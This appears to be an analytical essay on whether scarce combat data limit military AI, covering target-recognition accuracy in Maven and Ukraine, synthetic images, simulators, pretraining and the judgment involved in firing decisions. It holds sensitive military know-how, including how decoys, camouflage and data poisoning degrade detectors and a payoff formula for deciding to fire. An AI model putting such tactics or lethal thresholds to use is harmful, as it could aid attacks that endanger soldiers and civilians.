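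The test score also depends very little on how the system handles unfamiliar cases. A system that got all of them wrong would score about 90% on the test, and one that got all of them right would score about 95%. In the war, the same two systems would score 38% and 98%. Testers could show this difference by reporting accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, but a test set of 1,000 would contain only 50 unfamiliar cases, and those would have to resemble cases from a future war.

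A well-known example is the Air Force experiment that Major General Simpson made public in 2021, in which a targeting AI's accuracy fell to about 25% while its confidence stayed near 90%. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles had all changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls the change a "subtle tweak", but a missile seen from above has a different outline from one seen at a slant.

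Because all three things changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the collapse. Simpson's figure was also a spoken approximation ("maybe about 25 percent"), and the report does not give the number of images behind it. The result is good evidence that target recognition can collapse, but it doesn't measure how far it usually falls.

The misplaced confidence comes from how a typical classifier calculates probabilities. It scores each category it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two categories, a lead of 2.2 for "missile" over "no missile" gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻²·²), or about 0.9, whatever the picture shows. Training adjusts the scores only on the training images, so unless engineers add a mechanism for it, nothing lowers the confidence when an image resembles none of them.

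So a unit cannot rely on confidence scores to warn it that conditions have changed. It has to check some of the program's answers against the truth. A few checks can be enough when accuracy falls this far. A program that is right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting two or fewer of five independent cases right, so an officer who sees that result should stop trusting the 90% figure. In combat, though, it is hard to learn the true answer for even five cases before acting on the next one.

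Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told the same outlet that a system becomes brittle in this way when too much of its data comes from one vantage point. Makers of driverless cars can film pedestrians from the missing angles, but an air force can't do the same with a Chinese missile, so developers increasingly use synthetic data.

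### Project Maven's accuracy

Maven has a longer record, and its accuracy fell sharply more than once when it moved to a new place. Its first algorithms went to Somalia in December 2017. Developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, according to Shabibi. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that their detections were still wrong more than half the time. The software's markings also flickered on and off because it assessed each video frame separately, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Operators soon stopped using it. They started again after a specialist helped them adjust it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

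The algorithms became good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, it fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. Manson told The Wire China that retraining on new images restored accuracy but took time.

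The most widely quoted figures, 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Later accounts disagree about what the 60% measures. Air Force Times gives it as the overall rate, with under 30% in bad conditions, whereas the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives it as the rate for identifying a tank in good weather, with 30% in snow.

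If 60% is the overall rate and a fifth of the cases were in bad conditions, where the rate was 30%, the rate in good conditions must have been about 68%. It is unclear from either account whether the figures refer to recall or precision. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that comparing the algorithms with people was unfair, since the algorithms could search areas far too large for any human to examine.

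These figures describe models at least two years old, and image recognition has improved since. Official statements after 2024 have tended to give speeds instead. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, saying that the time one targeting cell took to go from detection to attack fell "from hours to minutes" in an exercise. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven but gives no percentage. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency now has formal evaluation criteria and has accredited two imagery models, one of them Maven's. Accreditation means that a model met the criteria, but a commander would still want to know how often and where it is wrong.

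The best recent evidence on accuracy is Manson's account of work on Chinese ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale and training algorithms on them. It eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the drone boats that might carry such software have a single camera, and a little sea spray on the lens can make them lose track of a ship. A large collection of ship pictures doesn't help much with this problem if few of them were taken through a wet lens.

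### An enemy who can change the data

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. An army may well repaint its trucks, for example, because its enemy has bought a new detector. Doctors also have little data on rare diseases, but a tumour does not change its appearance in response to a new scanner. Banks do face opponents who adapt, but a large bank sees millions of transactions a day and hears quickly from customers who have lost money. An army at war usually has fewer cases and learns of its mistakes more slowly.

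Whitty distinguishes between poisoning, which corrupts the data before a system learns from them, and deceiving a system that is already trained. Researchers have made image classifiers fail by slightly changing the brightness of pixels, adding a small patch to a corner of the picture and putting stickers on a stop sign that any driver would still recognise.

An army can poison its enemy's training data without breaking into a database. Engineers train their systems on what satellites and drones photograph, so an army under observation influences what goes into the training set. It can use one kind of camouflage consistently in peacetime and a different kind in war. Whitty recommends such measures to American forces. He wants them to record every time an enemy may have observed their equipment, to train only when light and cloud cover are suitable, and to consider changing the shade of an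 aircraft's paint.

Decoys reduce precision in particular, even when the detector itself is unchanged. The launcher detector in the earlier example flagged 90 of 100 real launchers and 198 other vehicles, a precision of 31%. If the enemy adds 300 inflatable launchers and the detector flags 90% of them, it produces 558 flags, of which 90 are right, and precision falls to 16%. If nets over half the real launchers also cut the detector's recall on those to 30%, it finds 60 launchers among 528 flags, and precision falls to about 11%.

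The enemy also influences *s*, the share of familiar cases in the formula for accuracy. An opponent who keeps creating unfamiliar cases will drive accuracy down from 56% towards 30%. If a system faces a capable enemy, its accuracy in the worst foreseeable conditions is usually a better guide than its average accuracy.

However, crews who spend the day hiding under nets fire fewer missiles, so even a mediocre detector may be useful because it makes the enemy hide. Hiding is also difficult in some operations. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker who found that automatic targeting captured less than half of camouflaged targets, considers autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives, where the targets are in the open.

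### CSET on scope and data

In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out a framework for commanders considering AI decision support. It groups the limits of these systems under scope, data and how people and machines work together. The first two bear directly on the premise that combat data are scarce, out of date or unlike the next fight. The 2024 paper by Probasco and colleagues gives much of the reasoning in more detail.

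A system's scope is what it is for and where people may use it. A program that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot has a narrow scope, so testers can check it thoroughly. Probasco and colleagues contrast it with early products built on language models, which offered an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to vehicles. Users are likely to use such a product for tasks that nobody has tested. It is also hard to judge whether there are enough data for the product as a whole, because there may be enough for one task but not for another.

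Physics governs where a ballistic missile will land, and engineers can check their calculations against test flights. Weather also follows physical laws, and forecasters have huge numbers of measurements from the atmosphere they are forecasting, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Nobody has comparable laws or measurements for what a general will decide, so predictions of those decisions need particular care. For the same reason, simulated data can work well for missiles and ships but may mislead about social and political behaviour.

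Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Ten thousand tosses of a coin can show very accurately that it lands heads half the time, but they don't help predict the next toss. An enemy's choice can be like a move in rock, paper, scissors. If a player chooses at random, with each move equally likely, no record of past games will let anyone predict the next move more than one time in three. More surveillance will not remove this kind of uncertainty, which is often mistaken for a shortage of data.

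CSET warns about poor-quality data, skewed collection and the small number of relevant cases from combat and war. It thinks traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable when cases are few, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context. That is plausible, but neither publication tests it by giving analysts and software the same limited evidence.

Probasco and colleagues also suggest reporting how often an event, such as an uprising, has followed certain signs in the past, instead of announcing a 90% chance that it will happen. That figure should come with the number of past cases. If uprisings followed in nine of ten similar cases, the rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the next case is like the others.

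CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may operate, and that units recertify repeatedly as conditions change. This is a sensible way to handle changing conditions as long as somebody notices the change, but Probasco and colleagues concede that operators cannot always tell when a system's performance has got worse.

### Where the scarcity is real

Armed forces also have more data than they can use. Before Maven, the United States was recording a great deal of drone video, and Manson describes a case in which five people watched a single screen all day and still missed a lot. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman argue that the volume, speed and variety of data, combined with more powerful models, have made superior analysis the critical element in military advantage. If they are right, the premise that combat data are scarce is too pessimistic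 as a general statement. Whether data are scarce depends largely on the task.

| Task | What is usually plentiful | What is usually scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and maintenance | Standard peacetime records | Wartime rates of use and damage |
| Finding common vehicles in images | Raw images and video | Good labels and images from the new theatre |
| Recognising rare or hidden weapons | Pictures of other equipment | Varied pictures of the weapon as the enemy will use it |
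| Predicting attacks in a long insurgency | Earlier attacks in the same area | Attacks that follow a change of tactics |
| Predicting the course of a new war | News, intelligence reports and histories | Comparable wars with known outcomes |

The premise that data are scarce is weakest for supply and maintenance. An army issues fuel and replaces engine parts every day, and it soon learns whether a part failed when the software predicted. These models can still fail when conditions change. Civilian models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The first month of a major war would probably cause similar failures in a model trained on peacetime exercises. But planners can compare its predictions with actual consumption within days, and an error is more likely to delay a delivery than to kill a civilian.

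For common vehicles, armies mainly lack labels and local images. Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine happened despite years of drone video, because the video showed other places. Armies can reduce this problem by collecting images of likely theatres and opponents beforehand, as the Pentagon did with Chinese ships. Because money and a few months of work can relieve this shortage, it is less serious than the premise of scarce combat data suggests, unless the work has to be done in the opening months of a war.

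The premise that combat data are scarce fits rare and hidden weapons much better. Their owners control when anyone sees them, and a new version may first appear in the attack that the detector is supposed to prevent. Failing to detect one of these weapons can also do the most harm.

Some predictions about combat can draw on more data than others. *Raven Sentry* describes an AI system that American intelligence analysts used in Afghanistan to predict where attacks would take place. A long insurgency produces many similar events in the same area, with recorded outcomes. A planner who wants to forecast the second week of a war over Taiwan has no earlier example of such a war to learn from.

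## How far the lack of data can be made good

Developers have four main ways to make up for scarce combat data. They can produce artificial examples, train a system in a simulator, start from a network already trained on ordinary images, or collect data during a war. Most published measurements concern recognising vehicles and steering drones.

### Synthetic images

To render a synthetic image, software places a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and calculates what a camera would see. The vehicle's position is set in the software, so every image comes with a correct label. For *RarePlanes* (2020), Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues put aircraft on virtual copies of 15 airports and varied the weather, vegetation, sunlight and camera angle. They produced 50,000 images with about 630,000 labelled aircraft. Their 253 real satellite scenes, labelled by hand, contained about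 14,700 aircraft.

They trained detectors on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested them all on real satellite images. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect detector scores 100. On a lenient version that tolerates loosely drawn boxes, the detector trained on real images scored 96.8 and the one trained only on synthetic images scored 87.0. A detector trained on synthetic images and then on about a tenth of the real ones scored 95.3. The gap was much wider when the detectors also had to sort civil aircraft into small, medium and large. The detector trained on real images then scored 92, the one trained only on synthetic images scored 59, and the one trained on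 both scored 89.

These results favour mixing, but Shermeyer and colleagues did not report results for a detector trained only on the tenth of real images, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed to the 95.3.

The detector trained only on synthetic images sometimes mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. A network can learn to rely on quirks of the rendering software, just as it can learn to rely on shadows in photographs. For example, if the renderer gives aircraft cleaner edges than anything else on the tarmac, relying on clean edges will reduce the training penalty as much as relying on wings, but in a real photograph the painted markings have clean edges too.

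*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, suggests that a few real images help because they correct such shortcuts. It cites evidence that networks trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic ones mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real examples may be enough to change how a network combines features, whereas relearning the features would take far more. The review still treats this explanation as an open question.

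It also finds that varying synthetic scenes often helps more than making them realistic. Engineers therefore randomise lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses widely, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range. Laboratory data often lack this variety. Major Christopher Clark, who leads AI work at the US Marine Corps' data office, complains in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* that synthetic data are very clean and orderly, and that systems trained on them often work poorly once deployed.

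Engineers can also generate images without building a scene. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has produced a picture that fits a written description. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, adapted such a model to 15 types of military vehicle, using only 8 or 24 photographs of each. The generator tended to show vehicles from the front, whatever angle the description specified. The researchers therefore made a second set of images in which outlines taken from 3D models fixed the vehicle's shape and angle. They then tested detectors on 449 real photographs, with these average precision scores:

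| Training images | 8 photographs per vehicle type | 24 photographs per vehicle type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Photographs and rendered images | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs, rendered images and generated images with outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Rendered images alone scored 26.6. Generated images based on eight photographs of each vehicle scored 52.9, less than the 62.9 scored by the photographs themselves. Adding both kinds of synthetic images to the photographs raised the score to 82.7, about as much as another 16 photographs of each vehicle would have done. Finding 16 more photographs of a common vehicle is probably less work than making synthetic images, but for a rare vehicle those photographs may not exist.

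The test was fairly easy. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the web, and the training and test photographs came from the same collection. The researchers also used ten more real photographs of each vehicle to choose the best version of each detector, so the smallest experiment needed 18 labelled photographs per vehicle in total. Small, half-hidden vehicles seen from the air would be harder to recognise.

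### Simulated radar

A vehicle's radar image changes with its angle to the radar, the position of its turret and the ground around it, so measuring every combination is impractical. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, tested whether networks could be trained on simulated images alone. They took 3D models of ten vehicle types from the internet and simulated the radar echoes from each at every half degree of the compass and three downward angles. Generating the resulting 21,600 images took about seven minutes on one graphics card. Networks trained only on these images identified the correct vehicle in about 86% of 3,203 measured images.

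The accuracy depended on details of the simulation. It was 78% when the researchers left out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and 79% when they simulated perfectly flat ground. Rough ground gave 82% to 86%, depending on the roughness. Training on nine kinds of ground together gave 87%, so a developer need not know beforehand where the vehicles will stand. However, the measured vehicles apparently all stood in the same field, so the real images don't test how well training on mixed ground works when the ground varies.

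Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two simulators using the same 3D models. Networks trained on images from one simulator were 81% accurate, those trained on images from the other were 86% accurate, and those trained on both were 88% accurate. The networks trained on both still classed a fifth of the T-72 tanks as T-62s, a similar Soviet type. Most of the researchers work for the company that developed the simulators. They report similar results from a trial with different vehicles and a different radar, in which the team never saw the test data.

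An accuracy near 88% with no measured training images weakens the claim that recognition always needs a large stock of real examples. But every test image showed one of the ten vehicles, so the test did not measure whether the networks could reject other objects, such as a bus or an inflatable decoy. The results can also be fragile. Camus and colleagues describe another method that reached almost 95% when the simulated vehicles closely matched the measured ones, but fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

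Developers can simulate a vehicle only if they know what it looks like. Anyone can download a model of a T-72, but developers may have no model of a launcher that its owner has kept hidden. Hofmeijer and colleagues argue that some real-world variation is impossible to anticipate, so the gap between synthetic and real images may never close completely. An enemy can widen that gap by adding nets, panels or decoys that the developers did not think of.

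Synthetic images can also be used for testing. After a failure like the Air Force program's, testers could vary the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles one at a time in synthetic images to find out which mattered. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have explored this use much less than training. The conclusions would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real sensor.

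### Practice in a simulator

A system that steers a drone must learn what to do as well as what things look like. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. This can take millions of attempts, so developers run them in a simulator, where crashes don't damage real drones.

The policy learns to fly the simulated drone, so it also learns any errors in the simulation. If the simulated motors respond instantly but the real ones take a few hundredths of a second, the real drone will begin every turn late. Engineers can vary the delay in the simulated motors so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values, or measure the real delay and add it to the simulator.

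*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flew using only its own camera and motion sensors. After training Swift in simulation, the researchers flew the real drone a few times while cameras around the hall recorded its true position. They used these recordings to measure the errors in Swift's estimates of its position and the difference between its real and simulated acceleration. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

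A few real flights were enough because the researchers could fly the same drone on the same course as often as they liked. Swift also relied on the course looking much as it had in training, and it had not learned to continue after a crash, as human pilots sometimes can.

Moving software from a simulator to a fighter aircraft took more work. In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, but the simulator gave it perfect information about its opponent's position. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 flew it against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights, and the Air Force did not announce who won. The trial was good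 evidence that software trained in simulation can fly a real fighter, but much weaker evidence that it can win a fight.

Some armed forces cannot test and correct their simulators this way. Vasankari (2026), a former naval officer, finds in the dissertation *War Machine Learning* that a lack of accurate simulators and operational data makes it hard to transfer learned policies to the real world.

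Tactics are harder to simulate than flight because the simulator must include an enemy. A test flight will reveal an error in the simulated drag of a wing, but no peacetime test can measure what an enemy commander will do in a war. A policy that wins a million simulated battles may be winning only because it exploits a weakness in the simulated opponent. More practice against the same opponent would make the policy better at exploiting that weakness and would also make its developers more confident in the policy.

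### Starting from general data

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection, often many millions of images, before adapting it to a narrower task. The network learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are as useful for recognising tanks as tractors. Suppose it summarises each picture in 1,000 numbers. If engineers leave the network unchanged and train only a final step that weighs those numbers, they use the military examples to set only about 1,000 weights per class instead of many millions.

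Fokkinga and colleagues used a detector already trained on large general image collections, then adjusted the whole network. This earlier training helps explain how the detector scored 62.9 with only 120 photographs, eight for each of 15 vehicles, and 83.1 with 360. A detector starting from random weights would probably have learned very little from so few. The researchers took their photographs from the web, so the general collections may have included similar pictures, or even some of the test pictures.

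Pretraining helps less when the new images look different from those used in pretraining. In the 40-class radar test described earlier, with ten examples per class, a network pretrained on radar images was right more than three times as often as a general-purpose one.

Infrared images have a similar problem. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, so a user can search for images by description, such as "a truck under a net". Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that these models, trained mainly on colour photographs, may be poorly suited to thermal images. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) examines detecting drones from the ground. Detectors trained first on synthetic infrared-like images and then on a small set of real ones worked better than those trained on the small set alone, but the synthetic images were no substitute for real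 thermal ones.

Overhead colour images are closer to ordinary photographs, but the objects in them are seen from unusual angles and are often very small. GEOBench-VLM, presented in 2025, tests vision-language models on satellite and aerial images. The best model answered about 42% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. Newer models probably do better.

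Larger pretraining collections seem to make detectors more robust. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that one design performed well on unfamiliar images after pretraining on a massive collection, but much worse after training on smaller ones. They also note that even large general models lose accuracy in specialised fields. General models are particularly weak on fine distinctions. Fokkinga and colleagues observe that a general image generator can draw a convincing armoured vehicle but lacks the information to draw a particular model of vehicle reliably.

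### Data from the war in Ukraine

Ukraine has collected real combat data on a scale few countries can match. The Decoder reports that it has gathered millions of hours of drone footage since February 2022, along with systematic combat statistics. In March 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allied countries and companies could train models on some of this data. The shared data includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukraine already uses the data to train the networks that detect targets in Delta, its battle management system.

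The platform lets developers train models without direct access to the sensitive databases. This is a sensible way to share secret data, but partners who cannot inspect all the images may struggle to check the labels or see which conditions are missing. The arrangement also depends on politics. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as a source of strategic leverage for Kyiv.

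The most impressive results reported from Ukraine come from drones that steer themselves through the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, estimates that self-steering raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The founder of The Fourth Law, a company that makes such systems, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, though the results were preliminary.

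The size of the improvement depends heavily on the hit rate without AI. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 put that rate at 30–50% for most units, and as low as 10% for new pilots. For a typical unit, a rise to 70–80% would therefore be less than a threefold improvement, whereas Bondar estimates a three- to fourfold one. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and units with the new drones may have had better pilots or easier targets. Euromaidan Press' undated article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says the drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

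Even if the higher figures are right, they are only partial evidence of how far a lack of data can be made good. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine developed these drones largely because jamming cut the radio links to its drones. The simplest version stores an image of the target and follows it by finding the same object in each new video frame, which requires little or no earlier footage of Russian tanks.

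Self-steering alone could greatly raise a drone's hit rate, even if the drone is no better at recognising a tank. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 75% of the time, but jamming breaks the link on four flights out of five. The overall hit rate is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. A drone that steers itself equally well without the link would hit 75% of the time. Combat data probably matter more for newer software, such as The Fourth Law's, which can recognise a target as it passes through shadow or behind trees instead of following a fixed patch of pixels.

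The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk estimates in Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of camouflaged targets. This is consistent with a hit rate of 75%, because a drone can only steer towards a target it has captured. If software captures 45% of the targets and drones hit 75% of those, they hit about 34% of all targets. A human operator may be able to find some of the targets that the software fails to capture.

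CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic about camouflage. It says AI software can counter disguises and decoys that deceive the human eye, and reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. But it adds that recognition models need continuous updates with real data as the enemy gets better at evading them. Matviyuk's experience suggests that, at least for his company, these updates have not kept up with camouflage nets.

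### Bombers in a museum

Sometimes an army can collect examples of enemy equipment without waiting for the enemy to show it. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled near the bases in lorries. According to press reports, the service had trained its AI on Soviet-built bombers in a museum at Poltava, in central Ukraine.

Museum aircraft were unusually good training examples because Russia still flew some of the same types. Engineers could photograph them from the angles at which a drone would approach and mark the weak points. The real bombers were large and stood in the open, so they were much easier to find than a tank under a net. But Russia had put car tyres on the wings of some bombers, and a US Central Command official said in 2024 that this made it difficult for image-recognition models to identify them as aircraft.

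The reports gave no accuracy figures for the software. Operators also steered drones over the mobile phone network, and automatic guidance was partly a backup in case they lost the connection. The number of bombers destroyed is therefore weak evidence of how well the museum training worked.

### Would Ukrainian data help elsewhere?

Ukrainian data should carry over best to another war against Russia on similar terrain. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain, which signed an AI agreement with Ukraine in August 2026, is considering using the data for decision support and identifying targets. British forces in eastern Europe could expect to meet many of the same vehicles, and the network's training images would already include snow and bare trees.

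A model trained on data from Ukraine could well lose accuracy in the Pacific, as Maven did outside the desert. A war over Taiwan would have different ships, vehicles and backgrounds. Footage from cheap drones flying low over fields may also be of little use for a detector that works with images taken from a satellite or across the water from a drone boat.

Ukrainian images might still make good pretraining data. Pretraining on related images helped in the radar test, and a network that has learned to spot Russian tanks under nets may need fewer images to learn to spot Chinese ones. Developers could test this now by training a network on Ukrainian footage, then measuring how many images it needs to learn to spot another army's vehicles on an exercise in a different climate.

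Records of how soldiers behave probably carry over to another army less well than pictures of their equipment. A model can learn where Russian crews hide their guns, but years of drone attacks have shaped those habits, and another army may start with different ones. The data will also become outdated. Ukraine can add new examples while the fighting continues, but after a ceasefire the supply will shrink and armies will keep changing their equipment.

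### What each remedy repairs

The four remedies do not repair the same defects.

| Defect | Synthetic images | Simulator practice | Pretraining | Wartime collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Largely, with some real images | Largely for steering, little for tactics | Largely, if the general images are similar | Yes, for equipment used in that war |
| Too old | Only if developers know what has changed | Only if they can measure the change | No, but retraining needs fewer new examples | Yes, while collection continues |
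| Mislabelled | Yes for new images, but not for existing ones | Avoids labels, but needs a correct reward | Little, though there are fewer labels to check | Only if people check the labels |
| Locked away | Partly, by replacing secret images | Partly, by replacing secret flight records | Partly, by reducing the number needed | Yes, for partners with access |
| Unlike the next fight | For conditions that developers foresee | For conditions that developers foresee | Partly | For a similar enemy and place |

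The shortage of examples is the easiest problem to fix, at least for vehicles whose appearance is known. With a 3D model, a pretrained network and a few dozen real photographs, a developer can now build a useful detector that once would have required thousands of labelled images. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that combat data are too scarce for reliable AI is therefore weaker for recognition than when they first made it.

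Disguises that an enemy has not yet used are much harder to prepare for. Wartime collection can supply pictures of them only after they appear, so the speed of retraining matters. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks. If collecting and labelling images and then retraining and testing the model takes two weeks, the model is out of date a third of the time. If it takes six weeks, each update arrives just as the enemy changes its camouflage again.

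Planning gains least from these remedies. A simulator can produce any number of campaigns, but reinforcement learning also needs a reward that ranks their results. The reward in a drone race can be progress towards the next gate, while for a campaign someone must first decide, for example, how many casualties a bridge is worth.

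## What clear judgment is and whether a machine can be trained in it

Deciding how many casualties a bridge is worth is an act of judgment, which Agrawal and colleagues define as working out what each action would be worth in each state of the world. In their model, a person chooses an action *x* without being sure of the state *θ*, and the result has a value, or payoff, *u*(*x*, *θ*). Prediction supplies the probabilities of the states, but the person also needs to know the payoffs. Standard decision theory assumes that the person already knows the function *u*, while Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it.

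Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, it would only need to know which action was better. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent payment than to refuse an honest one. Judgment therefore has to be more precise under uncertainty, because ranking the outcomes is no longer enough.

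### The same probability, two decisions

A soldier deciding whether to fire at a vehicle faces the same kind of problem. Suppose a recognition system gives a well-calibrated 80% probability that the vehicle is hostile. In one situation, the vehicle is speeding towards a checkpoint and will reach it in seconds. In the other, it is driving away on an open road and a drone can follow it. The payoffs below are invented, and letting a civilian vehicle go is set at zero.

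| Situation and action | If hostile (80%) | If civilian (20%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: fire | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Checkpoint: hold fire | −100 | 0 | −80 |
| Open road: fire | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Open road: hold fire | −5 | 0 | −4 |

Firing has a better average outcome than holding fire at the checkpoint, but a worse one on the road. The only outcome valued differently in the two situations is letting a hostile vehicle go. The earlier calculation for the launcher left out the harm from that outcome by counting "no strike" as zero.

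To include it, let *g* be how much better firing is than holding fire if the vehicle is hostile, and *h* how much worse firing is if the vehicle is civilian. Firing has the higher average payoff when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

At the checkpoint, *g* is 110 and *h* is 100, so the threshold is about 48%. On the road, *g* is 15 and the threshold rises to about 87%. An 85% reading from a better detector would change neither decision. But an officer who set the harm of losing the vehicle on the road at 20 instead of 5 would fire on the same evidence.

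### Judgment, skill and the law

In everyday speech, "good judgment" covers much more than setting payoffs. It also includes prediction, as when a sergeant looks at an empty street and senses an ambush. Predicting quickly and correctly is a skill, like shooting straight. Someone can have both skills and still care too little about the people who live on the street, so spotting ambushes better than the sergeant does not show that a machine can judge.

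Legal judgment concerns what the law permits, regardless of the average payoff. Moral judgment affects how much each outcome should count, but many payoffs have little to do with morality, such as the value of arriving an hour earlier compared with the fuel it takes. A lawful act can also seem wrong, and software that checked only whether a target was lawful would fire anyway. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes how George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier in an undignified and helpless state, although the law allowed it.

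An army's most important judgments are its objectives and the limits on how it pursues them, including the rules of engagement, which define when soldiers may use force. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat these as the military version of the function *u*. They think AI is little help in choosing objectives and limits, though it may help plan and manage the operation that follows.

### Rules fixed in advance

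A prespecified judgment, one that people have written down in advance, can cover any number of cases. For example, a warship's officers can decide that its defensive gun should shoot at anything flying towards the ship above a certain speed, and the gun can apply that rule to every incoming missile.

Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer can write into the software. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment depends on the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case after seeing the machine's prediction. In an organisation, rules set in advance concentrate power among the people at the top who write them, while case-by-case judgment moves decisions down to junior staff.

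There can be so many possible cases that specifying them all in advance is impractical. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, there are 1,024 possible situations and, with two possible actions in each, 2,048 payoffs to set. At one minute each, that would take about 34 hours. With twenty facts there are about 2.1 million payoffs, which would take about four years of nonstop work. Real rules cover many situations at once, but a rule such as "never fire at an ambulance" needs an exception for when someone shoots from one, and that exception needs its own conditions.

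### Three hard cases

Soldiers must not attack a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender, provided that the person neither keeps fighting nor tries to escape. This rule largely settles what soldiers should do, so the remaining task is mostly prediction, such as whether raised arms mean surrender. The word "clearly" still leaves some judgment, because soldiers must decide how much danger to accept while they find out. A rule based on visible signs also has gaps, because a badly wounded man may be unable to raise his arms and an enemy who learns the rule can fake the signs. A weapon could still follow a fixed rule never to fire at someone with raised arms, as long as its owners accepted that it would sometimes spare an attacker.

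A civilian lorry carrying shells to the front is normally a lawful target because of how the enemy is using it. A rule can specify this in advance, and a machine can be used to predict what is under the tarpaulin. The driver's status is harder to determine. Lawyers commonly distinguish between a civilian who delivers shells to a gun in action, and so temporarily loses protection from attack, and one who drives them from a factory to a port, whose death still counts as civilian harm. The driver's status changes somewhere between the factory and the gun, and a sharper image will not show where. An attack may also set off the shells and endanger people in nearby houses.

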